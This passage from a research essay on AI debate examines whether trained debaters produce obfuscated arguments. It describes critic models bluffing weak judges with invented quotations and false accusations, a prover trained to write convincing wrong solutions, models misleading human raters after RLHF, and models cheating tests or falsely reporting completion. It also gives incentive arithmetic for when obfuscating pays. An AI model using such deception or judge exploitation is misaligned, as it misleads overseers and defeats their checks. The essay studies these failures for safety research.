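The success depended on a word limit on critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues report in their account of the project that accuracy then collapsed. In the main runs, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over, but still let it reason privately at any length.

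When limited to 100 words, the critic settled on two strategies against the ordinary judge. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority. After training, the critic behaved the same way whether its prompt told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the proposer.

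One published debate shows the critic at its best. In an equivalent form of the problem, three positive numbers a, b and c multiply to 1, and their sum plus the sum of their reciprocals is 8. The task is to make the product of those two sums as small as possible. If E is the first sum, the product is E(8 − E). The three numbers must also be the solutions of

t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0.

The proposer showed that this equation can have three real solutions only if E is at least (√105 − 3)/2, or about 3.62. It used that value and got a product of about 15.86.

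But the condition is necessary but not sufficient. When E is exactly (√105 − 3)/2, the equation has only one real solution, so no suitable a, b and c exist. (The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.) The critic found this fairly subtle flaw and explained it in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the claim and ruled against the proposer.

### Bluffing a weaker judge

The critic behaved much worse against Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which couldn't reason privately and was easily swayed. It relied mostly on bluffs, inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes.

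When the proposer could reply to the critique, the weakened judge's verdicts became more reliable, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and a single critique. The proposer also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its replies, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it read arguments from both sides.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because, after training, they keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the defendant is guilty. This approach is reasonable as long as true objections persuade the judge more often than false ones do. They acknowledge that the silly tactics don't inspire confidence, and that the word limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

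### Choosing the most persuasive critiques

Training isn't the only way to find out which arguments a judge rewards. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. This method, called best-of-n, draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If we rank N candidates from worst (1) to best (N), the chance of keeping the candidate with rank r is

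(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The best of 50 candidates has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10. The critic's best critique is the one that leaves the judge least confident in the solution.

In the main experiments, both debaters were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the judge was a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B. The experiments covered 28 questions from sets of programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, and choosing the critic's most effective critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

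This seems to conflict with preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which training against a critic that didn't improve was no better than training without one. This may be because a long training run gives the proposer time to learn an unchanging critic's weaknesses, whereas choosing among ten answers doesn't. Best-of-n also works on one question at a time, so the proposer can't learn a trick that carries over to other questions.

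Arcadia Alignment's critic models often named false flaws before they found a real one. To save money, the team had turned off the model's private reasoning, so the critic had to work out its objections in front of the judge. It would announce a flaw, find that the step was fine and move on to another. By the time it found a real mistake, the judge was less likely to believe it.

The critic's objections don't show that it knew the answer was wrong, because the instructions forbade it from conceding. It also had no chance to search for the flaw before speaking. This result may therefore only resemble obfuscation, in which an opponent knows an answer is wrong but names the wrong step.

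One of the programming problems shows how little this has to do with large arguments. A token moves at random around a network with N arms, each M points long, starting from the centre. The program must calculate how many moves it takes, on average, to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula

N × M × (N × M + N − 1),

because it gave the right answer for the one example in the question.

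A weak critique called the formula "almost certainly wrong" but couldn't find an input on which it failed. It tried N = 2 and M = 1 and miscalculated the true answer as 6, which matches the formula. A stronger critique tried the same input and got 4. The judge then gave the solution no chance of being right, compared with 59% after the weak critique. The true answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. The stronger critique had therefore persuaded the judge with a real counterexample, even though it also miscalculated the answer.

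On another problem, the program had to find the cheapest combination of two kinds of machine. It used a search method that works only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises. In its best critiques, the critic correctly objected that the cost might not behave this way, but the program gave the right answer on every example the critic tried.

A failing example is easy to construct. Suppose we need 30 items, and one machine makes 10 items and costs 11, while another makes 1 item and costs 1. Thirty small machines cost 30, but the program outputs one large machine and twenty small ones, which cost 31. So the critic had located the flaw but couldn't demonstrate it, whereas in an obfuscated argument the critic wouldn't know where to look for it.

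### Training a prover and an estimator

The experiments so far used a simple critic. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a version of prover-estimator debate, with a prover in Alice's role and an estimator in Bob's. This protocol is meant to keep debaters from benefiting from obfuscation, so we might hope the experiment would show whether models try it.

Guan and Hou used questions about long passages and mainly trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, along with versions of 3 and 8 billion. Stronger commercial models decided whether subclaims were true. The estimator learned directly from those decisions. Its penalty for each subclaim was

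(y − p)²,

where p is its probability, and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it's false. The prover earned rewards for finding subclaims on which the estimator was badly wrong and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely relevant to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%.

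The abstract describes strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the results mostly show a failure to learn any strategy. Guan and Hou argue that this failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can find, not just from scale. They may be right, but three small models can't establish this, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained for only 120 iterations. They also acknowledge that their debates were shallow and that they didn't measure obfuscation, so we can't count the absence of obfuscated arguments as a success for the protocol.

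### How much does a spurious critique resemble obfuscation?

The critics that called correct proposals wrong resemble the dishonest opponent who says that a long honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The critic trained by Wells and colleagues also won by insisting that correct arguments were inadequate, often without showing what was wrong with them.

The resemblance ends when we ask what it would take to answer the charge. In these experiments, a spurious critique was cheap to refute:

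| What the critic did | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Called a correct solution incomplete | Asking which step is missing |
| Invented a quotation | Comparing it with the solution |
| Claimed that the proposer had misread the question | Rereading the question |
| Complained about real and complex numbers | Checking whether the difference affects the answer |
| Cast doubt on a correct step without naming an error | Checking that step |

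The critic used the last tactic in a debate that Kenton and colleagues ran with the weakened judge. The problem was to find positive numbers x and y such that y is three quarters of x and xʸ = yˣ. The proposer correctly found x = (4/3)⁴ and y = (4/3)³. The critic told the judge to look carefully at the proposer's derivative of ln t / t, but didn't say what was wrong with it.

The derivative, (1 − ln t)/t², was correct and can be checked in one line. The answer doesn't depend on it anyway, because substituting the two numbers into the original equation makes both sides equal to 4/3 raised to the power 256/27. The proposer defended its derivative, and the judge ruled in the proposer's favour.

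It's also unclear whether the critic learned this tactic in training. In one of their prompts, Kenton and colleagues told the critic that if it couldn't find an error, it should avoid calling the solution correct, because it might have missed the mistake, and should direct the judge to the part that deserved most attention. This advice is sensible if the argument is too long to search, but for a one-page solution it gives the critic a way to cast doubt on a correct answer after checking all of it.

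Letting the proposer reply helps, which is further evidence that these failures weren't obfuscation. A proposer can show that a quotation is invented or that a supposedly missing step is there, but a reply wouldn't settle a dispute over a thousand-step argument. The spurious critiques in the experiment by Wells and colleagues worked partly because the proposer couldn't answer the final one.

A more varied set of judges might help for a similar reason. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a result by Voudouris and colleagues that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. If one judge is impressed by capital letters, another may not be. Variety might help less against an obfuscated argument, because every juror would face the same long argument and an opposing debater who couldn't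 say where the flaw was.

If vague accusations earn rewards on short problems, the critic could plausibly keep making them on long ones, where the honest proposer can no longer answer. That would make honest long arguments harder to defend. But it wouldn't mean that a model had learned to construct a long false argument, which takes much more work than making a vague accusation.

### Why there was little room for obfuscation

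None of these projects reported an obfuscated argument in the strict sense. But the experiments gave debaters little opportunity to make one, so this is weak evidence that they won't learn to.

The arguments were short. Wells and colleagues restricted each piece of writing to 768 tokens, about a page. Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of the proposer's solution, but competition problems rarely need a long one, and their critic could go through every line privately before responding. Their limit on critiques could still help a false solution survive if the critic found the flaw but needed 300 words to explain it, though the difficulty would then be in explaining the flaw rather than finding it.

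The debates were also short, and none of the critic experiments asked the debaters to split an argument into smaller and smaller claims. The judge read the whole solution, one or two critiques and sometimes a reply. A proposer gains very little from making the false step hard to find by such splitting when the judge can read everything.

The judge in the mathematics experiments also ruled on the final answer, not on the argument. A judge or critic who can solve the problem may reject a wrong answer without finding the mistake. Finding a mistake also doesn't settle the debate, because a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who notices a flaw may then have to solve the problem alone, which removes some of debate's advantage. So locating a flaw was less decisive in these experiments than it is in the theory.

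In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to solve the problem privately, plant a single subtle error that changed the answer, and make everything else look rigorous. Early in training, the proposer tried to comply but often did so badly, and sometimes wrote in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later it ignored the instructions and solved the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with ordinary instructions.

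This suggests that giving the right answer was an easier way to win than hiding an error. But the proposer could solve most of these problems, and it might not be able to win honestly on a question it couldn't solve. The proposer could also locate the errors it planted, so they weren't obfuscation in the strict sense.

More training on the same problems might not have changed much. Kenton and colleagues tested proposers and critics from different stages of one run against each other. The critic improved during roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer during the first 40%, after which neither improved consistently. This plateau makes it less likely that either was about to discover a new strategy, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with longer arguments and more rounds.

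Some flaws may also have gone unnoticed. Even at its peak, the proposer trained by debate got about a quarter of the held-out problems wrong, and late in training it still relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which exploits debate prevents. They didn't categorize the wrong answers that got past both the critic and the judge, although Wang did so for models trained without a critic.

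## Is there evidence of flaws that models detect but cannot locate?

A debater facing an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong. Few debate experiments have checked for this directly. Other experiments come closer to doing so by comparing how well a model recognises wrong answers with how well it can explain what is wrong with them.

### A critic trained with the answer key

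Kenton and colleagues noticed that their critic stopped improving fairly early in training, so they tested whether it could do better. In two separate runs, they froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward. In one run, the critic acted as a judge and was rewarded for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. In the other, it was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

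The classifying critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, even on problems it hadn't trained on, but the persuading critic improved only slowly.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have held too firmly to its first assessment, or been too erratic to give the critic a clear signal to learn from. But the result would look the same if the critic often couldn't name the error and so could offer only a vague warning, which a sensible judge would ignore. They didn't study the critiques from these runs in detail, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

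The critic trained to persuade the judge may not have been able to identify the wrong solutions in the first place. It was a different critic from the one rewarded for its own verdict, and its reward depended on what the judge decided, which teaches mathematics much less directly. The result therefore doesn't establish that a critic could identify wrong solutions but couldn't convince the judge.

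Three measurements on the persuading critic would decide the matter:

- its private verdict on each solution, which would show whether it knew the answer was wrong
- whether its critique named a real mistake, according to a mathematician who had marked the solution
- how the judge responded to a correct critique of the same length that someone else had written

If the judge ignored even correct critiques, it was stubborn. If it accepted correct critiques, but the critic named the wrong steps even though its private verdicts were right, then the critic had detected errors it couldn't locate.

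The right solutions allow an easier test, since most of them contain no important mistake to name. If the critic had as much trouble persuading the judge to accept right answers as to reject wrong ones, the judge would more likely be the cause.

Even if a critic clearly detected an error but couldn't name it, that wouldn't be obfuscation here, because the solutions were short enough for the critic to check every line. The proposer was also trying to give correct solutions, so it presumably hadn't located its own mistakes either.

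### When the critic knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how a judge uses a better-informed critic. They didn't train any of the models. A proposer wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and a critic running on the same model decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition was "consultancy", in which the proposer argued for its answer and nobody replied.

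They scored the judge by its macro-F1. For right answers and wrong answers separately, this takes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and then averages the two. Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are correct, and recall is the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly, even if most answers are right.

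| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in percentage points | How often the judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
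| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a sample of debates in which the judge reached the correct verdict. The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes in the bottom two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. With only five pairings, we can't tell how much the critic's advantage and the judge's checking each matter, or whether both simply reflect stronger models.

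On the three successful pairings, the judge's verdicts were about as good as the critic's. A judge could match the critic by trusting it whenever it disagreed, even if it never named an error. That would work in this experiment because the critic was free to agree, so its disagreement was informative. It wouldn't work with a critic trained to win, which objects to nearly everything. Only the content of that critic's objections could help the judge, so the critic would have to find something the judge can check.

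The critics often found a counterexample, such as an input that makes the program fail or an example that breaks the proposed rule for a puzzle. This is some evidence that an equal opponent can expose ordinary mistakes, though a failing input doesn't show which line of a program is wrong.

When the critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a wrong answer, which means they usually failed to detect the error at all. An obfuscated argument should instead leave the critic rightly disagreeing but unable to say why. Further rounds of argument also changed almost none of the verdicts on these three pairings, so the debates never depended on narrowing a dispute to one step. Elasky and colleagues say that the worry about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format.

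### An early measurement of the gap

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure the difference between noticing a flaw and explaining it. They trained models to write answers, predict whether an answer had a flaw, and write critiques. They then had a model write two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. The first method picked the answer that the model predicted was less likely to be flawed. The second used the model's critiques, and counted an answer as poor if a critique of it was both valid and serious. People judged whether critiques of summaries met this standard, and a program did so for artificial tasks.

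The gap is the difference in quality between the answers chosen in these two ways:

gap = quality when choosing by prediction − quality when choosing by critique.

A positive gap suggests that the model can detect problems it can't describe. Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for a logic task called 3-SAT, and a negative gap for six-digit addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger.

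The 3-SAT result shows that a gap between detecting and locating flaws need not come from obfuscation. The task is to choose true or false for each of several letters so that every condition on a list holds, such as "a is true, or f is true, or g is false". To criticise a wrong answer, the model only has to name a condition that fails, and anyone can find one by going down the list. The models were still better at detecting that an answer was wrong than at naming a failed condition. Because the list is short, this gap reflects a limit on the models' ability to search.

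On summaries, the model may not have been noticing flaws at all. Saunders and colleagues point out that it could have recognised a particular writer's style and guessed that this person's summaries tended to be poor. A critic in a debate could likewise have a reliable hunch about an answer without knowing of any particular mistake. The comparison also favours critiques because someone else checks each one, so the model can try out an objection that it has little confidence in. A negative gap therefore doesn't prove that a model can explain everything it notices.

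In the same project, people wrote summaries with a deliberate error that was meant to be hard to spot, and recorded what it was. Other people found the error 27% of the time by themselves and 45% of the time when they could also see critiques from a model. These summaries were hard to check, but they weren't obfuscated in the strict sense, because the writers knew exactly where the flaw was.

### Finding the first wrong step

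In 2025, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* showed that language models had trouble finding the first mistake in students' solutions. Models from 2026 are much stronger, but they are still better at recognizing that a proof is flawed than at locating the error.

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 350 olympiad-style and 200 university-level proofs written by GPT-4o, an older model. Experts had marked the first wrong step in each flawed proof. GPT-5.4 had to reply in one line with either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. Wang and colleagues compared this with a much more laborious method, which breaks each proof into small moves and checks some of them in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics by computer.

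These counts follow from their published results:

| Proofs | Method | Flawed proofs | Called flawed | First wrong step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | One-line answer | 197 | 189 | 133 |
| Olympiad | Small moves and Lean | 197 | 189 | 146 |
| University | One-line answer | 70 | 66 | 42 |
| University | Small moves and Lean | 70 | 64 | 48 |

When it gave one-line answers, GPT-5.4 correctly called 189 of the olympiad proofs flawed, but named the wrong step in 56 of them, or about 30%. It also called 33 of the 153 correct proofs flawed, which makes its ability to detect flaws a little less impressive.

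The laborious method located 13 more of the olympiad errors. It used well over a hundred times as much text per proof, so it wouldn't be fair to use it against someone who wrote the proof with little effort. But it shows that at least some of the flaws GPT-5.4 misplaced could be located, which is unsurprising given that half of the olympiad proofs had 14 small moves or fewer.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* more cleanly separates knowing that a flaw exists from locating it, because it gave its checkers the correct answer. Three leading models wrote 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions, in numbered steps. Eight models, including one of those three, then looked for the first false step, with and without the answer.

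Once they had the answer, each of the eight models called between 86% and 99% of the wrong-answer solutions flawed. But on average they named the exact first error in only 38% of all flawed solutions, including some with correct final answers. A checker that raised as many objections but picked steps at random would have named the first error in about 10%.

The checkers detected that an answer was wrong but misidentified the step containing the error, as we would expect if the flaws were obfuscated. But the solutions contained ordinary mistakes by models that were trying to be right, and half of those with wrong answers had no more than about a dozen steps. So this pattern can be common without obfuscation. Seeing it in trained debaters would be little evidence that they obfuscate, unless it is more common there than in ordinary flawed solutions of similar length.

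### Does a debater need to find the first error?

The tests probably understate how well models would locate flaws in a debate. When given the correct answer, the physics checkers named a step after the first error 35% of the time and a step before it 11% of the time. Some of the later steps they named might still have won a debate. Suppose step 4 is false and step 9 repeats that claim. Bob can defeat the argument by showing that step 9 is false, even though a test would mark him wrong for missing step 4.

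*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) suggests one reason checkers notice errors late. A step can look acceptable given everything before it but fail to support what comes next, so a checker reading in order notices the problem only at the following step. This could matter in a debate because Alice may be able to defend the step Bob names as a reasonable consequence of the one before. But Bob can find the cause just by working backward through the argument, which is easy if there are a dozen steps.

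Human experts and AI annotators also disagree about where an argument goes wrong. In the physics test, they named exactly the same step in only about half of the solutions where both named one. On 19 solutions where both groups and the final answer key agreed, the checkers that had the correct answer found the exact error 63% of the time, so the gap between detecting an error and locating it is smaller there but remains.

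The physics test also shows that being told whether a conclusion is correct can distort a checker's view of the argument. The researchers told the checkers that a false answer was correct. When this answer contradicted a sound solution, the checkers objected to the solution much more often, and 83% of the new objections named a particular step in the reasoning. In the opposite test, the researchers told the checkers that a wrong solution had reached the right conclusion. Checkers had found the exact error unaided in 177 cases, and in 98 of these they now accepted the solution.

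So an opponent who is sure that an answer is wrong may confidently blame a sound step. This is a problem for debate, but it differs from the one Barnes and Christiano described, in which even careful checking doesn't single out a step.

Some errors also have no obvious location, depending on what counts as a step. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a false equation in only 33% of the failed solutions it examined. In one of the others, a model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 that someone ate at breakfast and did the rest of its calculations correctly. A program that looks for false equations would find nothing wrong, since 16 × 3 is 48, but a reader could ask what the 48 stands for, and there is no sensible answer. If the rules of a debate require Alice to say what each number stands for, this flaw becomes a false claim that Bob can point to.

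### Longer proofs

Research mathematics papers are closer in size to the arguments the theory is about. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 papers whose authors later corrected a total of 109 errors. GPT-5.4 mini checked each paper eight times and still missed about 40% of the known errors. It also flagged several other places per paper that matched none of them, though some of those may be real mistakes that nobody has reported.

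They also used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, found 54% of these in one attempt. It found 66% when it first rewrote each proof as self-contained pieces, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then checked them one at a time. Repeated checks of the pieces raised this to 71%, while repeated checks of the original proofs found almost nothing new.

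If the model had been sampling steps at random from an argument too large to search, more attempts should have found more errors. It seems more likely that it kept misreading the same passages, and that some of these became clearer when it saw them separately. If so, the errors were hard to find partly because of how the proofs were written. An honest opponent could then do better by reorganising an argument before attacking it.

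Proof length may also matter less than one might expect, at least for the models and proofs tested so far. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a version of Llama-405b scored 70% on a family of logic problems with some of the longest proofs in the collection, but only 21% on a family with shorter proofs.

These results are weaker evidence about obfuscation than they first appear. Barkallah and colleagues didn't tell the models that a proof was wrong, so a missed error could be a failure to detect it or a failure to locate it. Any test of this kind also needs an answer key, so it can test only for flaws that somebody has already found. A flaw that nobody could locate with feasible effort would be left out or would sit in a proof marked as correct. These tests can therefore measure how far models fall short of the people who made the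 key, but not how often arguments contain flaws that nobody can feasibly locate.

### Errors that training made convincing

Two projects from 2024 rewarded models for answers that others would accept, which might give them a reason to hide their mistakes.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are expected to approve of. The model answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. People hired to assess its answers from before and after training accepted more of the wrong answers from the trained model. Wen and colleagues compared only questions that the model got wrong both times, so the increase can't be explained by the trained model failing on different questions.

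This is important evidence that judge exploitation works on people as well as on model judges. It is much weaker evidence on whether the errors were hard to locate, because the people had no opponent to point them out. An equally able opponent could probably have refuted many of the wrong programs by running them on a few inputs, and could have quoted the passage to challenge a wrong answer about it. We also can't infer from approval rates whether the model knew where its errors were, or even that it had made any.

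Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave a model a more direct incentive to deceive. Their main aim was to train provers, as Elasky and colleagues describe it, to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. But they also trained a "sneaky" prover, which was rewarded when the verifier accepted its wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

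The sneaky prover shows that a model can be trained to write convincing wrong solutions. Whether it could have located its own errors depends on how it made them. If it worked out the right answer and then changed a step, it could have located the flaw, as could the writers who planted errors in summaries. If it produced many wrong solutions and training favoured the convincing ones, it may not have been able to. Either way, a school mathematics problem leaves little room to hide a mistake from an opponent who can check every line.

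The verifier was also smaller than the prover, so fooling it is weak evidence that an equally capable model would miss the flaws. A better test would be to give the sneaky prover's solutions to a fresh copy of the same model, tell it that the answers are wrong, and reward it for identifying the false step.

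## Does judge exploitation make obfuscated arguments more likely to be learned?

In experiments so far, debaters have often exploited the judge, but none has clearly used an obfuscated argument. Judge exploitation could still lead to obfuscated arguments if training went on for longer, or if designers fixed the judge's weaknesses and debaters had to find another way to win.

### How hidden flaws could take over

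The best reason to expect judge exploitation to make obfuscated arguments more likely is that review may filter out the mistakes that are easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. If they are right, and the model keeps producing more of what reviewers approved, its mistakes could become harder to spot over time.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that one wrong argument in 1,000 has a flaw no critic can find, and that the critics and judge catch 95% of the others. About 50 ordinary wrong arguments survive, along with the one with the hidden flaw. If the next 1,000 wrong arguments resemble the survivors, about 2% of them will have hidden flaws. After a second round the share is 29%, and after a third it is 89%.

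Now suppose that 99 of the original 1,000 arguments rely on something the judge misunderstands, so it accepts them even when a critic points out the mistake. These also survive every round, and they still outnumber the arguments with hidden flaws by 99 to one. Arguments with hidden flaws become the most common only after designers correct the misunderstanding. If this is right, judge exploitation delays obfuscation until the judge is fixed.

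Bowkis and colleagues are mostly worried about errors like the 99. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. That flaw is in the judge, and it would remain even if an opponent could find every mistake.

They do describe one kind of error that could be hard to locate even if nobody hides it. Ten research papers may each be sound but together make a conclusion look too certain, because their uncertainties are linked. Such a link can involve a whole group of papers even when no two of them are correlated. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, so someone who checked only the pairs could miss the problem. Bob might then know that the conclusion is overconfident without being able to say which papers depend on each other, though he could often guess by looking for papers that use the same technique.

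### What happened when people closed the loopholes

The physics debates are a small example of debaters moving from easy exploits to harder ones. Barnes and Christiano describe a series of rule changes to fix problems such as evasion and ambiguity. A dishonest debater could also ask the same question over and over, so the debate never reached a point the judge could understand. The team responded by making debaters give up part of their score to choose where the debate went next.

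Another problem was that counting wins rewarded overconfidence. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest answer looks better 98% of the time. The team stopped counting wins and used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. After all these repairs, obfuscated arguments were the problem the team couldn't fix. These arguments had seemed less useful in free-form debates, where easier tactics still worked.

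So closing the easy exploits did make obfuscation more prominent, at least among people. But these people were searching for weaknesses in the rules rather than learning by trial and error, and Irving and others had described the general problem years earlier. A model in training receives a score, which contains no guidance about what to try next.

The debater may have read about obfuscation, however, because the recipe has been on the internet since 2020. The recipe also starts from an answer "that may or may not be true", so Alice needn't know where the flaw is, or even whether there is one. Models already do something a bit like this when they defend an answer they are unsure of with related claims that sound plausible, so obfuscation looks closer to ordinary behaviour than a thousand-step deception does.

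I​t isn't that close, because the recipe needs claims that Bob can't settle, and ordinary rationalising doesn't aim for that.

### Does one win teach the model how to get another?

The invented numbers above are based on the assumption that rewarding an argument with a hidden flaw leads to more such arguments. This assumption seems to be the weakest part of the case for "yes".

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which splits a change in a trait into two parts. Selection makes a trait more common because outputs that have it earn more. Transmission covers changes in the trait itself as training proceeds. If an output either has the trait or doesn't, the direction and strength of selection depend on the covariance between the trait and the reward,

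p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

where p is the share of outputs that have it. When p is tiny, selection is slow even if the trait pays well.

A model can reuse a trick such as impersonating the judge on almost any question, but it can't reuse an obfuscated argument. The skill of choosing claims that Bob can't settle could carry over. But the winning argument also had a length, a tone and a subject, and the reward doesn't indicate which of these mattered.

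The first attempts at obfuscation would probably lose, which makes it even harder to learn. *Trait Hitchhiking* tracked three internal features of a model while it trained on school mathematics. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with the direction in which training moved it. If elaborate strategies behave the same way, a few clumsy failures would make the model less likely to try again. The correlation can change later in training, but by then the model may hardly ever attempt the strategy. Three features in a school mathematics run are weak evidence about such complicated strategies, but the argument that training selects against strategies that lose doesn't depend on them.

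### Does half an obfuscated argument earn anything?

A complicated strategy is much easier to learn if each part adds a little reward. Whether each part of an obfuscated argument does so depends on how much Bob can check.

Both cases below use the argument that doubles in size with each round and always contains one false step. In the first, Bob can't assess any step in advance, perhaps because each requires an expensive experiment, so he guesses which side to attack at every split. In the second, he can check any 50 steps before he objects.

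| Rounds | Steps | Chance the false step escapes if Bob guesses | Chance it escapes if Bob can check 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 0% |
| 6 | 64 | 98% | 22% |
| 7 | 128 | 99% | 61% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 95% |

If Bob has to guess, obfuscation helps Alice from the first split, before it is complete, and training could reach long arguments through a series of small improvements. This remains true even if Bob is good at guessing, because each extra round gives him another chance to go wrong.

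If Bob can check 50 steps, Alice gets no reward from the first five rounds. The critics in the mathematics experiments were in Bob's position, since they could check every line of a solution. A model trained under those conditions would have to write a fairly large obfuscated argument before it got any reward for obfuscating.

A debater might learn to make obfuscated arguments another way. On questions the size of a research project, an honest debater also has to write long arguments, and training would reward it for writing them well. Alice would then already know how to write a thousand-step argument, and would only have to learn to spread the doubt evenly across the steps. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from competition problems to larger tasks.

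### A choice between an exploit and obfuscation

Suppose Alice is debating hard questions, and designers keep repairing the judge. The win rates here are invented:

| What Alice does | Original judge | After one repair | After many repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a short exploit | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Gives her best honest answer | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Obfuscates well | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Obfuscates badly | 5% | 5% | 5% |

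The repairs help the judge recognise bad steps. They don't help Bob find one, so the rates for obfuscation stay the same. If a share q of Alice's attempts at obfuscation turn out well, her average win rate from trying is

0.70q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.65q.

Against the original judge, the exploit works better than even perfect obfuscation. After one repair to the judge, obfuscation works better than the exploit if more than 85% of the debater's attempts at it succeed. After many repairs, the exploit is nearly useless, so obfuscation only has to work better than honesty, which it does if more than 54% of attempts succeed.

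A beginner won't be that good. If 10% of Alice's attempts turn out well, trying to obfuscate wins 11.5% of the time, and repairing the judge pushes her toward honest answers. She could improve with practice, but she gets very little. If she tries to obfuscate in one output per thousand, 100,000 outputs contain 100 attempts, of which ten turn out well and seven of those win. Four or five of the 90 bad attempts also win, so more than a third of her wins reinforce bad attempts.

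Questions that Alice can't answer are more worrying. She may know that her answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If her honest attempts win only 5% of the time, then even after many repairs, her best option is clumsy obfuscation, which wins 11.5% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues report that cheating and false claims seem to get worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But these exploits are short, and someone could expose them by running the code or reading the tests. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. So the evidence supports the argument's claim that models turn dishonest when honesty can't win, but we can't infer much from it about how elaborate the dishonesty becomes.

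### Repairs can lead to better work

Closing an exploit can push training toward a harder one, but it can also lead the model to start doing the task. Rosu and Wang (2026) saw both outcomes in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They planted hidden behaviours in the instructions of other models and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor to investigate those models and find the behaviours.

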